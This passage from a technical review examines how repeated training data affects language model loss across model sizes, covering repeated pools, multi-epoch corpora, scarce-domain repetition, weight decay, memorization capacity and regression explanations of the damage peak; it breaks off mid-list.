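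That may be too much to expect, because the peaks are broad. The median peak is 3.1% above the loss with no repeats, but only 1.8% above whichever is higher, the loss with no repeats or the loss with the most repeats tested. So much of the damage often remains even at extreme repeat counts. At 500 repeats, the largest model could still be the worst affected when the damage is measured in compute, and a mid-size maximum might appear only at higher repeat counts or over a wider range of model sizes.

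In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained five models with 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, so training length scaled with model size. For each model, half of those tokens came from a pool shown eight times. On web text, repetition raised the smallest model's loss by 0.032 bits per byte (a measure that averages over bytes of text instead of tokens) and the largest model's by 0.022. On code, the increases were 0.034 and 0.027. They ran each setting three times, and the increase in loss was clearly above zero at every size.

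This comparison shows no mid-size peak either, but it uses only eight repeats, far below the most harmful count that the 2026 formula gives for any of these models (about 40 for the largest). Loss rose less in the larger models, even though eight repeats is closer to their most harmful counts. This may be partly because, as in the table above, differences in loss shrink as models improve, even when the compute needed to undo them does not. Chai and Xiong did not convert these results into compute. They offer another explanation, which concerns how researchers count parameters.

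### What counts as model size

Embeddings are the tables that convert tokens into the lists of numbers a network works with, and its output back into scores for each token. Their size depends on the vocabulary, so they can make up most of a small model's parameters. Chai and Xiong count model sizes without embeddings, but in their whole-corpus experiments the harm from repetition followed the total count more closely. Their model labeled 45 million has 1.71 times that many parameters when embeddings are included, while the one labeled 1.2 billion has only 1.08 times as many. They calculated that this difference alone would make the harm 22% to 39% smaller at 1.2 billion, and the measured reductions were 33% on web text and 21% on code.

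The problem is greater in the Qwen3-style models, which have a vocabulary of 151,670 tokens and separate embedding tables for input and output. Embeddings make up 85% of the 34-million-parameter model, leaving fewer than 5 million parameters in its three layers. They make up 51% of the 344-million-parameter model. From the smallest model to the largest, the total parameter count grows tenfold, but the count without embeddings grows 34-fold.

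The formula for the worst repeat count depends on whether model size includes embedding parameters. A power law drawn through the smallest and largest models has an exponent of about −0.96 with embeddings and −0.62 without them. The second value is closer to the exponents of the 2022 band, −0.50 and −0.56. Excluding embeddings also reduces the apparent growth in the worst pool, the amount of repeated text at which damage peaks. Per parameter, this pool is about nine times larger for the largest model than for the smallest when embeddings are included, and less than three times larger when they are not.

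### Extending the formula to large models

The published formula gives a worst repeat count of two for a model with 30 billion parameters. The count falls below one at about 60 billion parameters, which makes no sense because each document in the pool must appear at least once. With the exponent of −0.62, the count falls below one at about 560 billion parameters.

The team also fitted the worst repeat count to compute:

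worst repeat count = 1.47 × 10⁷ × C^−0.25.

For models trained at the Chinchilla ratio, the compute version does not reach one repeat until about 20 trillion parameters. It declines more slowly because it combines runs of different lengths, and longer training adds compute without moving the peak much. Within the tested range, the version based on model size is the better guide. At 344 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the compute version gives about 240 repeats, but the measured peak was at 155. Beyond that range, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 300, so they are of little use to someone deciding how often they can safely repeat a large model's training data.

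Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must fail for very large models. They suggest that its failure at that scale means the capacity to memorize grows faster than compute. Their fit does not quite support this, because the worst pool size grows as C^0.93, slightly more slowly than compute. The worst repeat count falls because the pool size still grows faster than the amount of training text. Their abstract published with the International Conference on Machine Learning leaves out the claim about growth relative to compute.

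### How secure the measurements are

The team trained only one model for each combination of size, length and repeat count, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. That variation is probably too small to explain the peaks. Chai and Xiong found that two independent runs of a 59-million-parameter model differed by 0.0011 bits per byte, about 0.1% of the loss, and most of the 2026 peaks are at least ten times larger. The positions of the peaks are less certain, because a small error can shift the apparent maximum of a broad peak a long way.

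The choice of documents is another source of chance. The team cut every document off at 2,048 tokens, so the 34-million-parameter model's worst pool contained at least 25 documents, but perhaps not many more. At 20,000 repeats, its pool would have held about 3,400 tokens, which two documents could fill. A different random draw of documents might have produced more or less harm, and runs that differ only in their random starting parameters would not reveal that variation.

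CEL values also depend on a curve with three adjustable constants, fitted to only six data points. The team checked that leaving out any one point did not overturn the largest model's result. The values are harder to interpret for runs longer or shorter than the Chinchilla amount, because all six points come from runs at exactly 20 tokens per parameter. If another ratio suits these models better, a run can appear to waste or save compute for reasons unrelated to repetition.

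The experiment used light weight decay, a single rule for setting the learning rate and exact copies of documents. Stronger weight decay might have lowered the peaks, since it reduced overfitting in Lovelace and colleagues' whole-corpus experiments. The fresh text probably also contained pages that paraphrase one another. Several of the same researchers report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning change a model's parameters in more similar ways as the model becomes more capable. Paraphrases may therefore act more like repeats in larger models. If so, some repetition was already harming the larger control models, and the experiment would understate the full harm to models of that size.

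The evidence that compute losses grow with model size is also limited at the largest sizes. The CEL rose only from 0.19 to 0.21 between 34 million and 93 million parameters. Most of the increase came from the two largest models, and the final rise, from 0.26 to 0.33, depends on a single 344-million-parameter model trained at one length.

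## Experiments that repeat a whole corpus or a chosen domain

Developers are more likely to train on an entire corpus several times, or to repeat one valuable source, such as mathematics or text in a language with little online material, than to deliberately repeat a tiny random sample of their text a hundred times. Experiments on these more likely kinds of repetition have not found the most harm in mid-sized models. Their results also conflict on whether larger models tolerate more repeats or fewer, mostly because the teams kept different things constant as they increased model size.

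| Repeated text | What stays constant as models grow | How harm changes with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Small random pool (2022) | Total tokens and repeated fraction | At a high repeat count, rises and then falls |
| Small random pool (2026) | Tokens per parameter and repeated fraction | At each model's worst count, wasted compute rises |
| Whole corpus | Distinct text and repeat count | Rises steadily |
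| Chosen domain plus fresh text | Distinct domain text and total tokens | Rises, so the best repeat count falls |
| Chosen domain plus fresh text | Tokens per parameter and the distinct domain text's share of training | Falls slightly, so the best repeat count rises a little |

Repeating a whole corpus more times at a fixed training length leaves less distinct text. With 100 billion training tokens and 1,220 repeats, a whole-corpus run would have only 82 million distinct tokens, whereas the 2022 models still saw 90 billion. Such a run is unlikely to show the recovery that the 2022 models showed at very high repeat counts, because a model that has memorized its whole corpus has nothing new to learn from.

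The domain experiments also differ in that they look for the number of repeats that helps a model most, beyond which further repeats start to do harm. Hernandez and colleagues chose their repeated text at random, so it taught the models little that the fresh text could not. By contrast, a team that repeats its only German text tests the model on new German text, and the first several repeats help a great deal.

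### Four passes over a whole corpus

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. Whenever they repeated text, they repeated all of it. In one comparison, they trained two 8.7-billion-parameter models on 178 billion tokens each, one with no repetition and the other with four passes over 44 billion tokens. The model trained on repeated text finished with a loss only 0.5% higher, which on Kaplan and colleagues' curve is equivalent to losing about 6% of the effective parameters. In a separate test of 4.2-billion-parameter models, average scores on 19 language tasks also changed little up to about four passes.

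The team expressed the declining value of repeats as effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful:

effective data = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))].

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R − 1 is the number of passes after the first, and 15 is a fitted constant. Four passes are worth as much as 3.7U fresh tokens, and 16 passes as much as 10.5U. No number of passes is worth more than 16U.

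This formula can account for repeats that stop helping a model but not for repeats that make it worse, and both occurred in the experiments. With 100 million distinct tokens, adding parameters and passes lowered the loss at first but eventually raised it. The formula also greatly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 passes.

The four-pass result does not contradict the 2022 extrapolation that two repeats could harm a 175-billion-parameter model, because it does not test that claim. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters, the 2022 band of heavy damage starts at about 11 repeats (using the corrected exponents), so four repeats fall below it. The 8.7-billion-parameter model also had far more repeated text to memorize relative to its size, about 5 distinct tokens per parameter. Two repeats in the 2022 design would give a 175-billion-parameter model a pool of 5 billion tokens,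 or 0.03 per parameter, which it could memorize far more easily.

### A penalty that grows with model size

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace and colleagues sought a formula that also covers harmful repeats. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text for up to 16 passes. The runs with more than one pass covered five model sizes, from 25 million to 500 million parameters.

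They began with the single-pass runs, whose loss follows

L = 1.84 + 217 / N^0.30 + 4,964 / T^0.43,

where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. The second term is the cost of limited model size, and the third is the cost of limited training. They then used this formula to calculate the loss that each multi-pass run would have reached if all its tokens had been new. The actual loss was higher, and the simplest description of the gap needs only one fitted constant, P:

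penalty = P × (R − 1) × N / U.

With a weight decay of 0.1, the usual setting, P is about 0.023. The penalty doubles if the number of parameters or extra passes doubles, or if the amount of distinct text halves.

Suppose a corpus has 200 million tokens and each model sees it eight times. The published constants give these values in nats:

| Parameters | Cost of limited model size | Repetition penalty | Sum |
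|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.06 | 0.04 | 1.10 |
| 250 million | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 500 million | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

The penalty from repetition is five times as large for the 250-million-parameter model as for the 50-million-parameter one, but the larger model still predicts better. At 500 million parameters, the added penalty outweighs the benefit of the larger size. The mid-sized model therefore has the lowest loss, even though the harm from repetition rises steadily with size. A more accurate version of the formula, with four constants, gives penalties of 0.02, 0.14 and 0.34 from smallest to largest model, and the ranking stays the same. In that version, each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

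A large model can still be the best choice if it is trained for fewer passes. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes had a loss 0.14 nats lower than a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the earlier team's baseline curve, which came from another group's models and fitted their own single-pass runs poorly. With a refitted baseline, the earlier method also favors larger models.

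The penalty formula cannot produce a peak at mid-sized models because its harm rises with model size at every repeat count. Its creators acknowledge that it does not cover double descent. Their experiments were also unlikely to reveal a peak, because they stopped at 16 repeats and the 2022 band for a 500-million-parameter model starts at about 56. That band describes small pools and may not apply to whole corpora. If it does apply, these experiments covered only the side of the peak where harm is still rising.

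### Weight decay as a remedy

When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, P fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. At a weight decay of 3.0, P was 0.0008. In the example of 200 million tokens seen eight times, raising weight decay to 1.0 increases the best model size from about 245 million parameters to about 670 million, which is somewhat larger than the models in the repeated runs.

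However, strong weight decay raises the loss when no data repeats, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much repetition the compute budget requires. With 250 million distinct tokens, the formula predicts that a weight decay of 1.0 starts to give a lower loss than 0.1 at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At three times that budget, the team trained with each setting, using the model size and number of passes that the formula recommended for it. The loss was 0.13 nats lower with the stronger weight decay.

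Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that weight decay could determine whether a larger model helped at all. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and chose the best number of passes for each. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The team then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together:

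| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, loss fell at every increase in model size, from roughly 3.8 to 3.5 nats on the team's fitted curve. Tuning therefore made large models worthwhile, but it did not make them more tolerant of repetition than small ones, since the larger models still did best with fewer passes over the data.

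Kim and colleagues relate this result to theoretical work showing that well-chosen regularization eliminates double descent in regression. Because they repeated the whole corpus, their runs do not show whether tuned weight decay would also remove a peak caused by repeating a small pool of text within otherwise fresh data.

### Repeating a scarce domain

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied how often to repeat a scarce source when other text is plentiful. In more than 2,000 training runs, they mixed limited amounts of German, French, Swahili, mathematics and other text with fresh generic text, and measured loss on new text from the scarce source. The best number of repeats rose as training continued and reached 15 to 20 in the main experiments.

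The team contrasts this with the four-pass rule for whole corpora and credits the fresh text with preventing overfitting. That explanation is plausible, but the contrast exaggerates the difference. Four passes is roughly the point up to which repeated text is nearly as good as new text, whereas 15 to 20 repeats gives the lowest loss. Whole corpora can also reach their lowest loss after many more than four passes, as they did after 8 to 16 in Kim and colleagues' tuned runs.

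For a given number of training tokens, larger models reached their best repeat count sooner. When 100 million tokens of German made up a fifth of the training text, the larger models eventually got worse at German, while the smallest had leveled off or were still improving. The larger models still reached a lower loss before they began to overfit.

Another option is to accept slightly worse text to repeat it less. The team tried this with 101-million-parameter models and a filter that ranked web pages by quality. After 30 billion training tokens, models trained on a broader selection, from the 90th to the 99th percentile, reached a loss of 2.33, while models that repeated only the top 1% reached 2.80.

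Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, provide the clearest evidence that the best repeat count falls with size when the amount of domain text is fixed. They took 100 million tokens from one domain and made them 80% of the training text, so each additional repeat lengthened the run by 125 million tokens. Every run followed its own complete learning-rate schedule. These were the best of the seven counts they tested at every size:

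| Parameters | PubMed (biomedical papers) | Caselaw (court decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 48 | 48 |
| 50 million | 32 | 32 |
| 80 million | 16 | 24 |
| 200 million | 12 | 12 |
| 520 million | 8 | 12 |

The highest count tested was 48, so the smallest model might have benefited from a higher one. Using the 80-million-parameter model's best count for the 520-million-parameter model would have raised the larger model's loss by 0.85 nats on PubMed and 2.49 on Caselaw. To avoid such errors, the researchers extrapolated the loss curves of the three smallest models and shortlisted three counts for each larger model. Every shortlist included the best of the seven original counts.

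The trend was less regular on Proof-Pile-2, here a collection of formal mathematics and code. The best repeat counts tested were 12, 16 and 8 for models with 35 million, 50 million and 80 million parameters, although the researchers did not test the same counts at every size. For the 520-million-parameter model, they compared 4, 8 and 16 repeats. Eight repeats beat 16 by 0.52 nats across six pairs of runs, and by 0.51 nats across six more pairs with new random seeds. The eight-repeat runs also used half as many training tokens as the 16-repeat runs. Four repeats did slightly worse than eight.

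Loss on generic text often kept falling after the domain loss had begun to rise. When the 50-million-parameter model went from 16 to 32 repeats of Proof-Pile-2, its loss on new text from that domain rose by 0.19 nats and its loss on generic text fell by 0.22. The longer run also contained twice as many generic tokens, so this result does not show that repetition left general ability unharmed. A model that saw those tokens without the repeats might have improved more.

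Wang and Kanamori also tested whether the longer training schedule alone caused the harm. They fixed training at 4 billion tokens and reduced the domain's share from 80% to 40%, which cut the repeats from 32 to 16. The domain loss fell by 0.23 nats, so schedule length cannot explain all of the harm. But this change also tripled the amount of generic text, and they decline to attribute the harm specifically to memorization.

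### When training text grows with the model

Wang and Kanamori trained all models on the same number of tokens at a given repeat count. Eight repeats meant 1 billion tokens, or 29 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 2 for the largest. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, tested whether this choice affects the trend. With total tokens fixed, they also found that larger models did best with fewer repeats. When they instead gave every model the same number of tokens per parameter, more than 100, and increased the distinct domain text in proportion, the best repeat count rose slightly with model size.

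For these runs, the team chose one domain at a time and set its distinct text at 1/40, 1/20 or 1/10 of the training tokens. They repeated it one to seven times and filled the rest of the run with fresh web text. The best count depended more on the domain than on model size:

| Domain | Best repeat count |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5–6 |
| Code | 4–5 |
| Wikipedia | 3–4 |
| Medical text | 3–4 |

Domains with a lower loss generally tolerated more repeats. The best number of repeats had a correlation of −0.94 with the lowest loss, 0.40 with model size and 0.02 with the share of distinct domain text. With only four domains, it is hard to tell whether low loss itself or some other property of mathematics and code explains the pattern.

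The value of repeated text relative to new text also varied by domain. When the team kept a domain's total share of training constant and replaced distinct text with repeats, up to four repeats did little harm in mathematics, but on Wikipedia the loss rose sharply after two. The four-pass rule for general web text therefore does not apply to every source.

The team used the same method to look for harm outside the repeated domain. They trained models on mathematical text repeated one, two or four times and found that loss on scientific papers and news barely changed. As in the small-pool experiments, the amount of fresh web text stayed constant, so a shortage of it could not hide or exaggerate the effect of repetition. The result suggests that modest repetition of a good source does little harm to other domains, but it provides little evidence about a hundred repeats, because four is far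 below the counts that did the most damage in the small-pool experiments.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter adjustment, also affected how many times the data could be repeated before the domain loss began to rise. Many training runs lower the rate toward the end. When Li and colleagues started lowering it earlier, the loss began to rise after fewer repeats. A constant rate allowed the most repeats. They suggest that small adjustments late in training let a model fit repeated passages more closely. A schedule that allows more repeats may still finish with a higher loss, so a constant rate is not necessarily a remedy.

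Li and colleagues used a constant learning rate after a short warm-up in their main runs, as did Sedova and colleagues. The other teams in this section lowered the rate during training. Some of the difference between the best repetition counts in these studies may come from the schedule instead of the data or the model.

### Why the size trends differ

The ratio N / U in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty may explain why the trends differ. When the amount of distinct text is fixed, a larger model has more parameters per distinct token, so the penalty grows. The penalty stays the same if distinct text grows in proportion to the model. In the four-constant version with the usual weight decay, however, the penalty still grows by about 40% each time the model and its corpus double in size. The formula therefore leaves the direction of the trend uncertain, and the runs by Li and colleagues are better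 evidence about domain repetition because they measured it directly.

Figures from Sedova and colleagues support the same explanation. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in training was 9.5% for a 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter one. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. If these shares refer to the end of training, they correspond to about 19 and 20 repeats, so the best number of repeats hardly changed across a fivefold increase in model size. The larger model's tests stopped at about 20 repeats, however, so its true best number may be higher.

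Keeping tokens per parameter constant does not make every kind of repetition safer for larger models. When Chudnovsky and colleagues held that ratio constant and repeated small random pools, the most harmful repeat count fell steeply as models grew. Their result is compatible with Li and colleagues' because the most useful repeat count for a domain and the most harmful count for a random pool are different quantities. So far the two have also been far apart, at about 3 to 6 repeats for the domains and 150 or more for the pools. The gap may close in much larger models, but the 2026 formula is too uncertain at that scale to predict the model size at which it would.

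## Why the damage peaks in the middle: theory and calculation

The usual explanation for the peak has two parts. First, memorizing the repeated pool lowers the average training loss even if the model gets worse at everything else. Second, at intermediate repeat counts the pool is both learnable and big enough to use up much of the model's capacity. Hernandez and colleagues' short calculation for the first part holds up well. The second part, which has to explain where the peak falls, fits their results reasonably well but not those of 2026.

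### What memorizing the pool is worth

Training minimizes the average loss over all training tokens, including the repeated ones. Suppose an 800-million-parameter model would have a loss of 2.0 nats on all its text if it memorized nothing. Now suppose it memorizes the repeated tenth perfectly, for a loss of zero, and becomes as bad as a 400-million-parameter model on the rest, for a loss of 2.2. Its average loss is

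0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98.

This is slightly below 2.0, so the training objective favors the memorizing model even though it has lost half its effective size.

The same reasoning gives the largest sacrifice that pays. If the loss without memorization is L and the loss on fresh text rises by Δ, memorizing lowers the average whenever (1 − f)(L + Δ) is less than L, or

Δ < f × L / (1 − f).

The table compares this limit with the worst damage that Hernandez and colleagues reported at each repeated fraction. The limits and the last column are not in their paper. The last column converts lost effective size into nats, using the curve implied by their two rough losses. On that curve, halving a model's size raises its loss by 10%.

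| Repeated fraction | Largest rise that pays (nats) | Reported loss of effective size | Rise this implies (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06 | 1.15 times | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.22 | about 2 times | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10 times | 0.7 |
| 90% | 18 | 73 times | 1.6 |

At 3% and 10%, the damage comes close to the limit, but that agreement depends on which curve is used. On Kaplan and colleagues' flatter curve, the implied rises would be about half as large. If the damaged model is compared with one of 340 million parameters instead of 400 million, the implied rise at 10% is 0.25 nats, slightly over the limit. At 50% and 90%, the limit is too loose to predict anything, and a shortage of fresh text adds to the damage. The loss of the 344-million-parameter model of 2026 also stayed far below its limit, rising by 0.076 nats when the limit was 0.33.

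The arithmetic doesn't show that the sacrifice is necessary. A model that memorized the pool without losing any of its other abilities would have an average loss of 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.80, much lower than 1.98. Since harmless memorization would best satisfy the training objective, something else must prevent it, and the proposed reason is limited capacity.

Training might also fail to find the better of two solutions, because it moves in small steps and never compares two finished models. Finally, the inequality includes neither the repeat count nor the pool size, so it cannot explain why damage peaks at 100 repeats instead of 10 or 10,000. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a large pool shown a few times is too big and too rarely repeated to memorize, while a tiny pool takes up little of the model's capacity.

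### How much room the pool takes

Researchers have since measured how much a language model can store, so this suggestion can now be tested. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorization. As the team enlarged the training set, the amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

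In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information models store. They wrote biographies of invented people with random birthdays, employers and other details, then calculated how many bits a model must store to recall those details as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports an estimate of about 0.8 bits per parameter from very small transformers trained on random data.

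Ordinary text takes less room to store than random tokens because the model can already predict part of it. The room needed per token is roughly the model's loss on new text, divided by 0.693 to convert nats to bits. A loss of 2.0 nats therefore means about 2.9 bits per token. None of the papers makes the comparison below, which uses each model's worst pool.

| Model | Worst pool (tokens) | Bits needed | Share of capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Share at 1 bit | Effective size lost |
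|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million (2022) | 100 million | 290 million | 10% | 36% | more than 50% |
| 344 million (2026) | 4.5 million | 19 million | 1.5% | 5.5% | 18% |
| 34 million (2026) | 50,000 | 350,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

The claim that memorization uses a large share of capacity is plausible for the 2022 model. The 1-bit figure is probably more relevant there because the model saw each passage about 100 times. The claim looks wrong for the 2026 models. Even if embeddings store nothing, their 1-bit shares rise only to 11% for the larger model and 7% for the smaller.

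In all three cases, the model also lost more effective size than the pool should have occupied. If storage only removed parameters from general use, the 344-million-parameter model would have lost at most about 5% of its effective size, but it lost 18%. Either the models stored the pool very inefficiently, or memorizing it harmed them in some way other than taking up capacity.

Morris and colleagues found double descent where a capacity explanation predicts it. When they trained on text without duplicates, loss on new text was highest when the training set held about as much information as the model could store. Loss fell quickly with larger training sets, perhaps because a model that can't store every passage separately has to rely on patterns that many passages share. But their models trained only on the set they were memorizing. In the 2026 experiments, the most harmful pools were far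 below that capacity threshold, and fresh text made up the other nine tenths of training.

### When storing the pool pays

A pool of repeated data may matter long before it is large enough to fill the model's capacity, because general knowledge could use all of that capacity too. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this competition for capacity by mixing invented biographies into web text. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. Models below a certain size recalled almost none of the biographies, while models above it recalled most of them. This threshold size was lower when biographies made up more of the training text.

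More repetition did not necessarily help. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each person about 3,000 times. It did not lack room. At 50 bits per person, which is about right for Allen-Zhu and Li's similar data, the 320,000 biographies come to 16 million bits. That is only about 11% of what such a model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. (This estimate is not in either paper.)

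Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. An ideal model with limited capacity would use each unit of capacity for whatever lowers the average loss most. In a small model, every unit lowers the loss more when used for web text, so none goes to the facts. As the model grows, extra capacity improves performance on web text less, and eventually using it for the facts lowers the loss more. The theory predicts that the critical share of biographies falls as a power law in model size. The team confirmed this for the invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia.

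This account suggests why small models escape the harm from a repeated pool: they never memorize it. It can also be extended to predict the worst repeat count, although Gu and colleagues do not do so. One bit of capacity spent on the pool saves one bit of loss, or 0.693 nats, at each of the R appearances. Spent on general knowledge, it helps very slightly on every fresh token. Near 800 million parameters, the 2022 losses imply that removing 1% of a model's parameters adds about 0.00275 nats per token. If a model with N parameters stores c bits in each, one bit is 1/(cN) of its capacity, and losing it costs 0.275/(cN) nats on each of the 0.9 × T fresh tokens. The pool becomes worth storing when

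0.693 × R > 0.9 × T × 0.275 / (c × N),

so the break-even repeat count is about 0.36 × (T/N) / c. It is proportional to training tokens per parameter.

As repeats rise above the break-even count, the ideal model stores more of the pool, and its loss on fresh text rises. The harm peaks at about 1.9 times that count, when storing the whole pool first becomes worthwhile and takes up about 43% of capacity. Beyond that peak, more repeats mean a smaller pool, so the harm shrinks. For the 800-million-parameter model of 2022, with 125 tokens per parameter, the predicted peak is at 84 repeats if c is 1 and 23 if c is 3.6. The measured peak was at roughly 100 repeats. At 1,220 repeats and 2 bits per parameter, the calculation predicts the worst damage at about 28 million parameters. The worst-hit models in the experiment had 10 million to 100 million parameters.

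This is a good match for such a crude calculation, but the same calculation fails on the 2026 experiment. With 20 tokens per parameter, it predicts a peak at about 4 to 13 repeats for every model size, far below the measured 155 to 1,400.

One possible reason is that models can't memorize a passage that quickly when most of their training text is something else. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. At a twentieth of a bit per parameter, the pool of repeated text that most harmed the 344-million-parameter model would just about fill the model's capacity.

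That match is probably a coincidence. At the same rate, the 800-million-parameter model's pool would be seven times too large to store, yet the model's loss on the pool was close to zero. The rate would not help with the 34-million-parameter model either, because junk reduced storage by only a factor of 1.3 when each fact appeared 1,000 times. When each fact appeared 100 times, junk reduced storage by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 after Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful passage. The marker does not increase the model's capacity, so most of the shortfall must have come from how much the model had learned by the end of training. This supports an explanation based on the speed of memorization rather than the space it takes.

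### A regression model with copied examples

Chudnovsky and colleagues show that a similar hump can arise in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Nothing in their model is specific to transformers or language.

Each example has many features, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and its label is an exact weighted sum of them all. The learner uses only the first m features. The remaining, hidden features contribute an amount z to each label, with variance s². Because the hidden features are unrelated to the visible ones, the learner can't predict z on a new example. In a finite training set, though, z will correlate by chance with some of the visible features, and the learner will fit those correlations as if they held in general.

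The training set has n fresh examples and r copies of each of d pool examples, for a total of T = n + rd rows. The derivation has four steps.

1. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Copying an example r times multiplies its squared error in this sum by r.
2. Let X_u and X_d hold the visible features of the fresh and pool examples, with one row per example, and let z_u and z_d hold their hidden contributions. Define C_u = X_uᵀX_u and C_d = X_dᵀX_d, which record how strongly each group constrains the weights. The learned weights differ from the true ones by

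 a = (C_u + rC_d)⁻¹ (X_uᵀz_u + r X_dᵀz_d).

3. The size of this error depends on the variance of the second bracket. The fresh examples contribute s²C_u, and the pool contributes s²r²C_d. If the copies were r separate examples, each with its own hidden features, their accidents would partly cancel and contribute only s²rC_d. Exact copies share the same accident, so nothing cancels.
4. On a new example, the learner misses the hidden contribution and also makes the error a. The expected test loss is therefore

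 s² × [1 + tr((C_u + rC_d)⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) (C_u + rC_d)⁻¹)],

 where tr, the trace, adds up the errors over all m weights.

100 copies of an example contribute 100 times the gradient of a single copy. They multiply the variance of its noise by 10,000, whereas 100 separate examples would multiply it by only 100.

With few repeats, the pool contains many different examples, and their random quirks mostly average out. With many repeats, the learner fits each pool example almost exactly, but the pool has very few examples. Each one fixes the weights in only one of m directions, and the fresh examples determine the rest. In between, the pool has enough examples to distort the weights in many directions, and each is repeated often enough to outweigh the fresh data.

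The figures below give the size of the hump for a small case with 100 visible features and 10,000 rows, a tenth of which come from the pool. They follow from the formula but are not in the paper.

| Repeat count | Distinct pool examples | Extra test loss, as a share of s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0% |

### Where the regression peak falls

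Chudnovsky and colleagues locate the peak by evaluating their formula numerically and running simulations. When there are many features and far more rows than features, it can also be found by algebra, which the paper does not attempt. The fresh examples then constrain every direction about equally, so C_u is close to n times the identity matrix. The pool's part of the extra loss becomes

(s²/2) × [1/√(1 − 4fq/(1 + q)²) − 1], where q = r × m / T.

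The damage is largest when q is 1, so the worst repeat count is T/m and the worst pool has f × m distinct examples. A rougher derivation, which treats the pool examples as exactly perpendicular to one another, gives m × f/(1 − f) distinct examples. This overestimates the number by 11% when f is 10% and by 100% when f is 50%.

The formula matches the language models in two ways. The hump is broad, with about a third of the peak harm remaining when the repeat count is ten times higher or lower than at the peak. The worst pool also involves only a fraction f of the model's directions, or a tenth of them when f is 10%. The pool can do severe harm without filling the model because its accidents distort weights that the model also uses for everything else. This could help explain why models lost more effective size than storing the pool should have taken.

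The regression matches the 2022 experiment less well on how closely the learner has fitted the pool when the damage peaks. At the regression peak, the learner has fitted only about half of each pool example's hidden contribution, which leaves a quarter of the original squared error. In the 2022 experiment, the loss on the pool was already near zero at the peak.

The comparison with measured trends is more damaging. If the number of features m stands for model size, the worst repeat count is proportional to tokens per parameter, just as in the knapsack calculation. Both accounts therefore make the same predictions about scale:

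| What changes | Predicted worst repeat count | Measured worst repeat count |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, with total tokens fixed (2022) | Falls in proportion to size | Falls roughly with the square root of size |
| Model size, with tokens per parameter fixed (2026) | Stays the same | Falls almost in proportion to size |
| Training length, with model size fixed (2026) | Rises in proportion to length | Hardly changes |

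Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that the regression agrees with the last of these measurements, because its peak depends only weakly on the number of fresh examples. When the repeated fraction is fixed, as in their language models, the worst pool size, f × m, depends only weakly on that number, but the worst repeat count must rise as training gets longer, because a pool of constant size has to fill a tenth of a longer run.

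The regression could still match the data if m stood for something other than the number of parameters. Setting T/m equal to the measured peaks gives an m of about 490,000 for the 34-million-parameter model and 44 million for the 344-million-parameter one, a ninetyfold increase for a tenfold increase in size. m would also have to grow with training length. Nakkiran and colleagues' effective model complexity does increase with longer training, which gives the idea some support, but no one has independently measured such a quantity in these models. As it stands, the regression explains why there is a hump but predicts the wrong position for it.

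### Learning knowledge and fitting noise

Li and colleagues use a different regression model to explain the best repeat count for a chosen domain.

In their model, text consists of separate units of knowledge, and each training example shows one of them with some random noise added. A few units are common and most are rare. The frequency of the k-th most common unit is proportional to k^−α, and the error from not knowing it is k^−β. A model of size N can represent only the N most common units. Its error on new examples has three parts:

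- **Unrepresented knowledge:** units too rare for the model to represent. More passes do not change this part.
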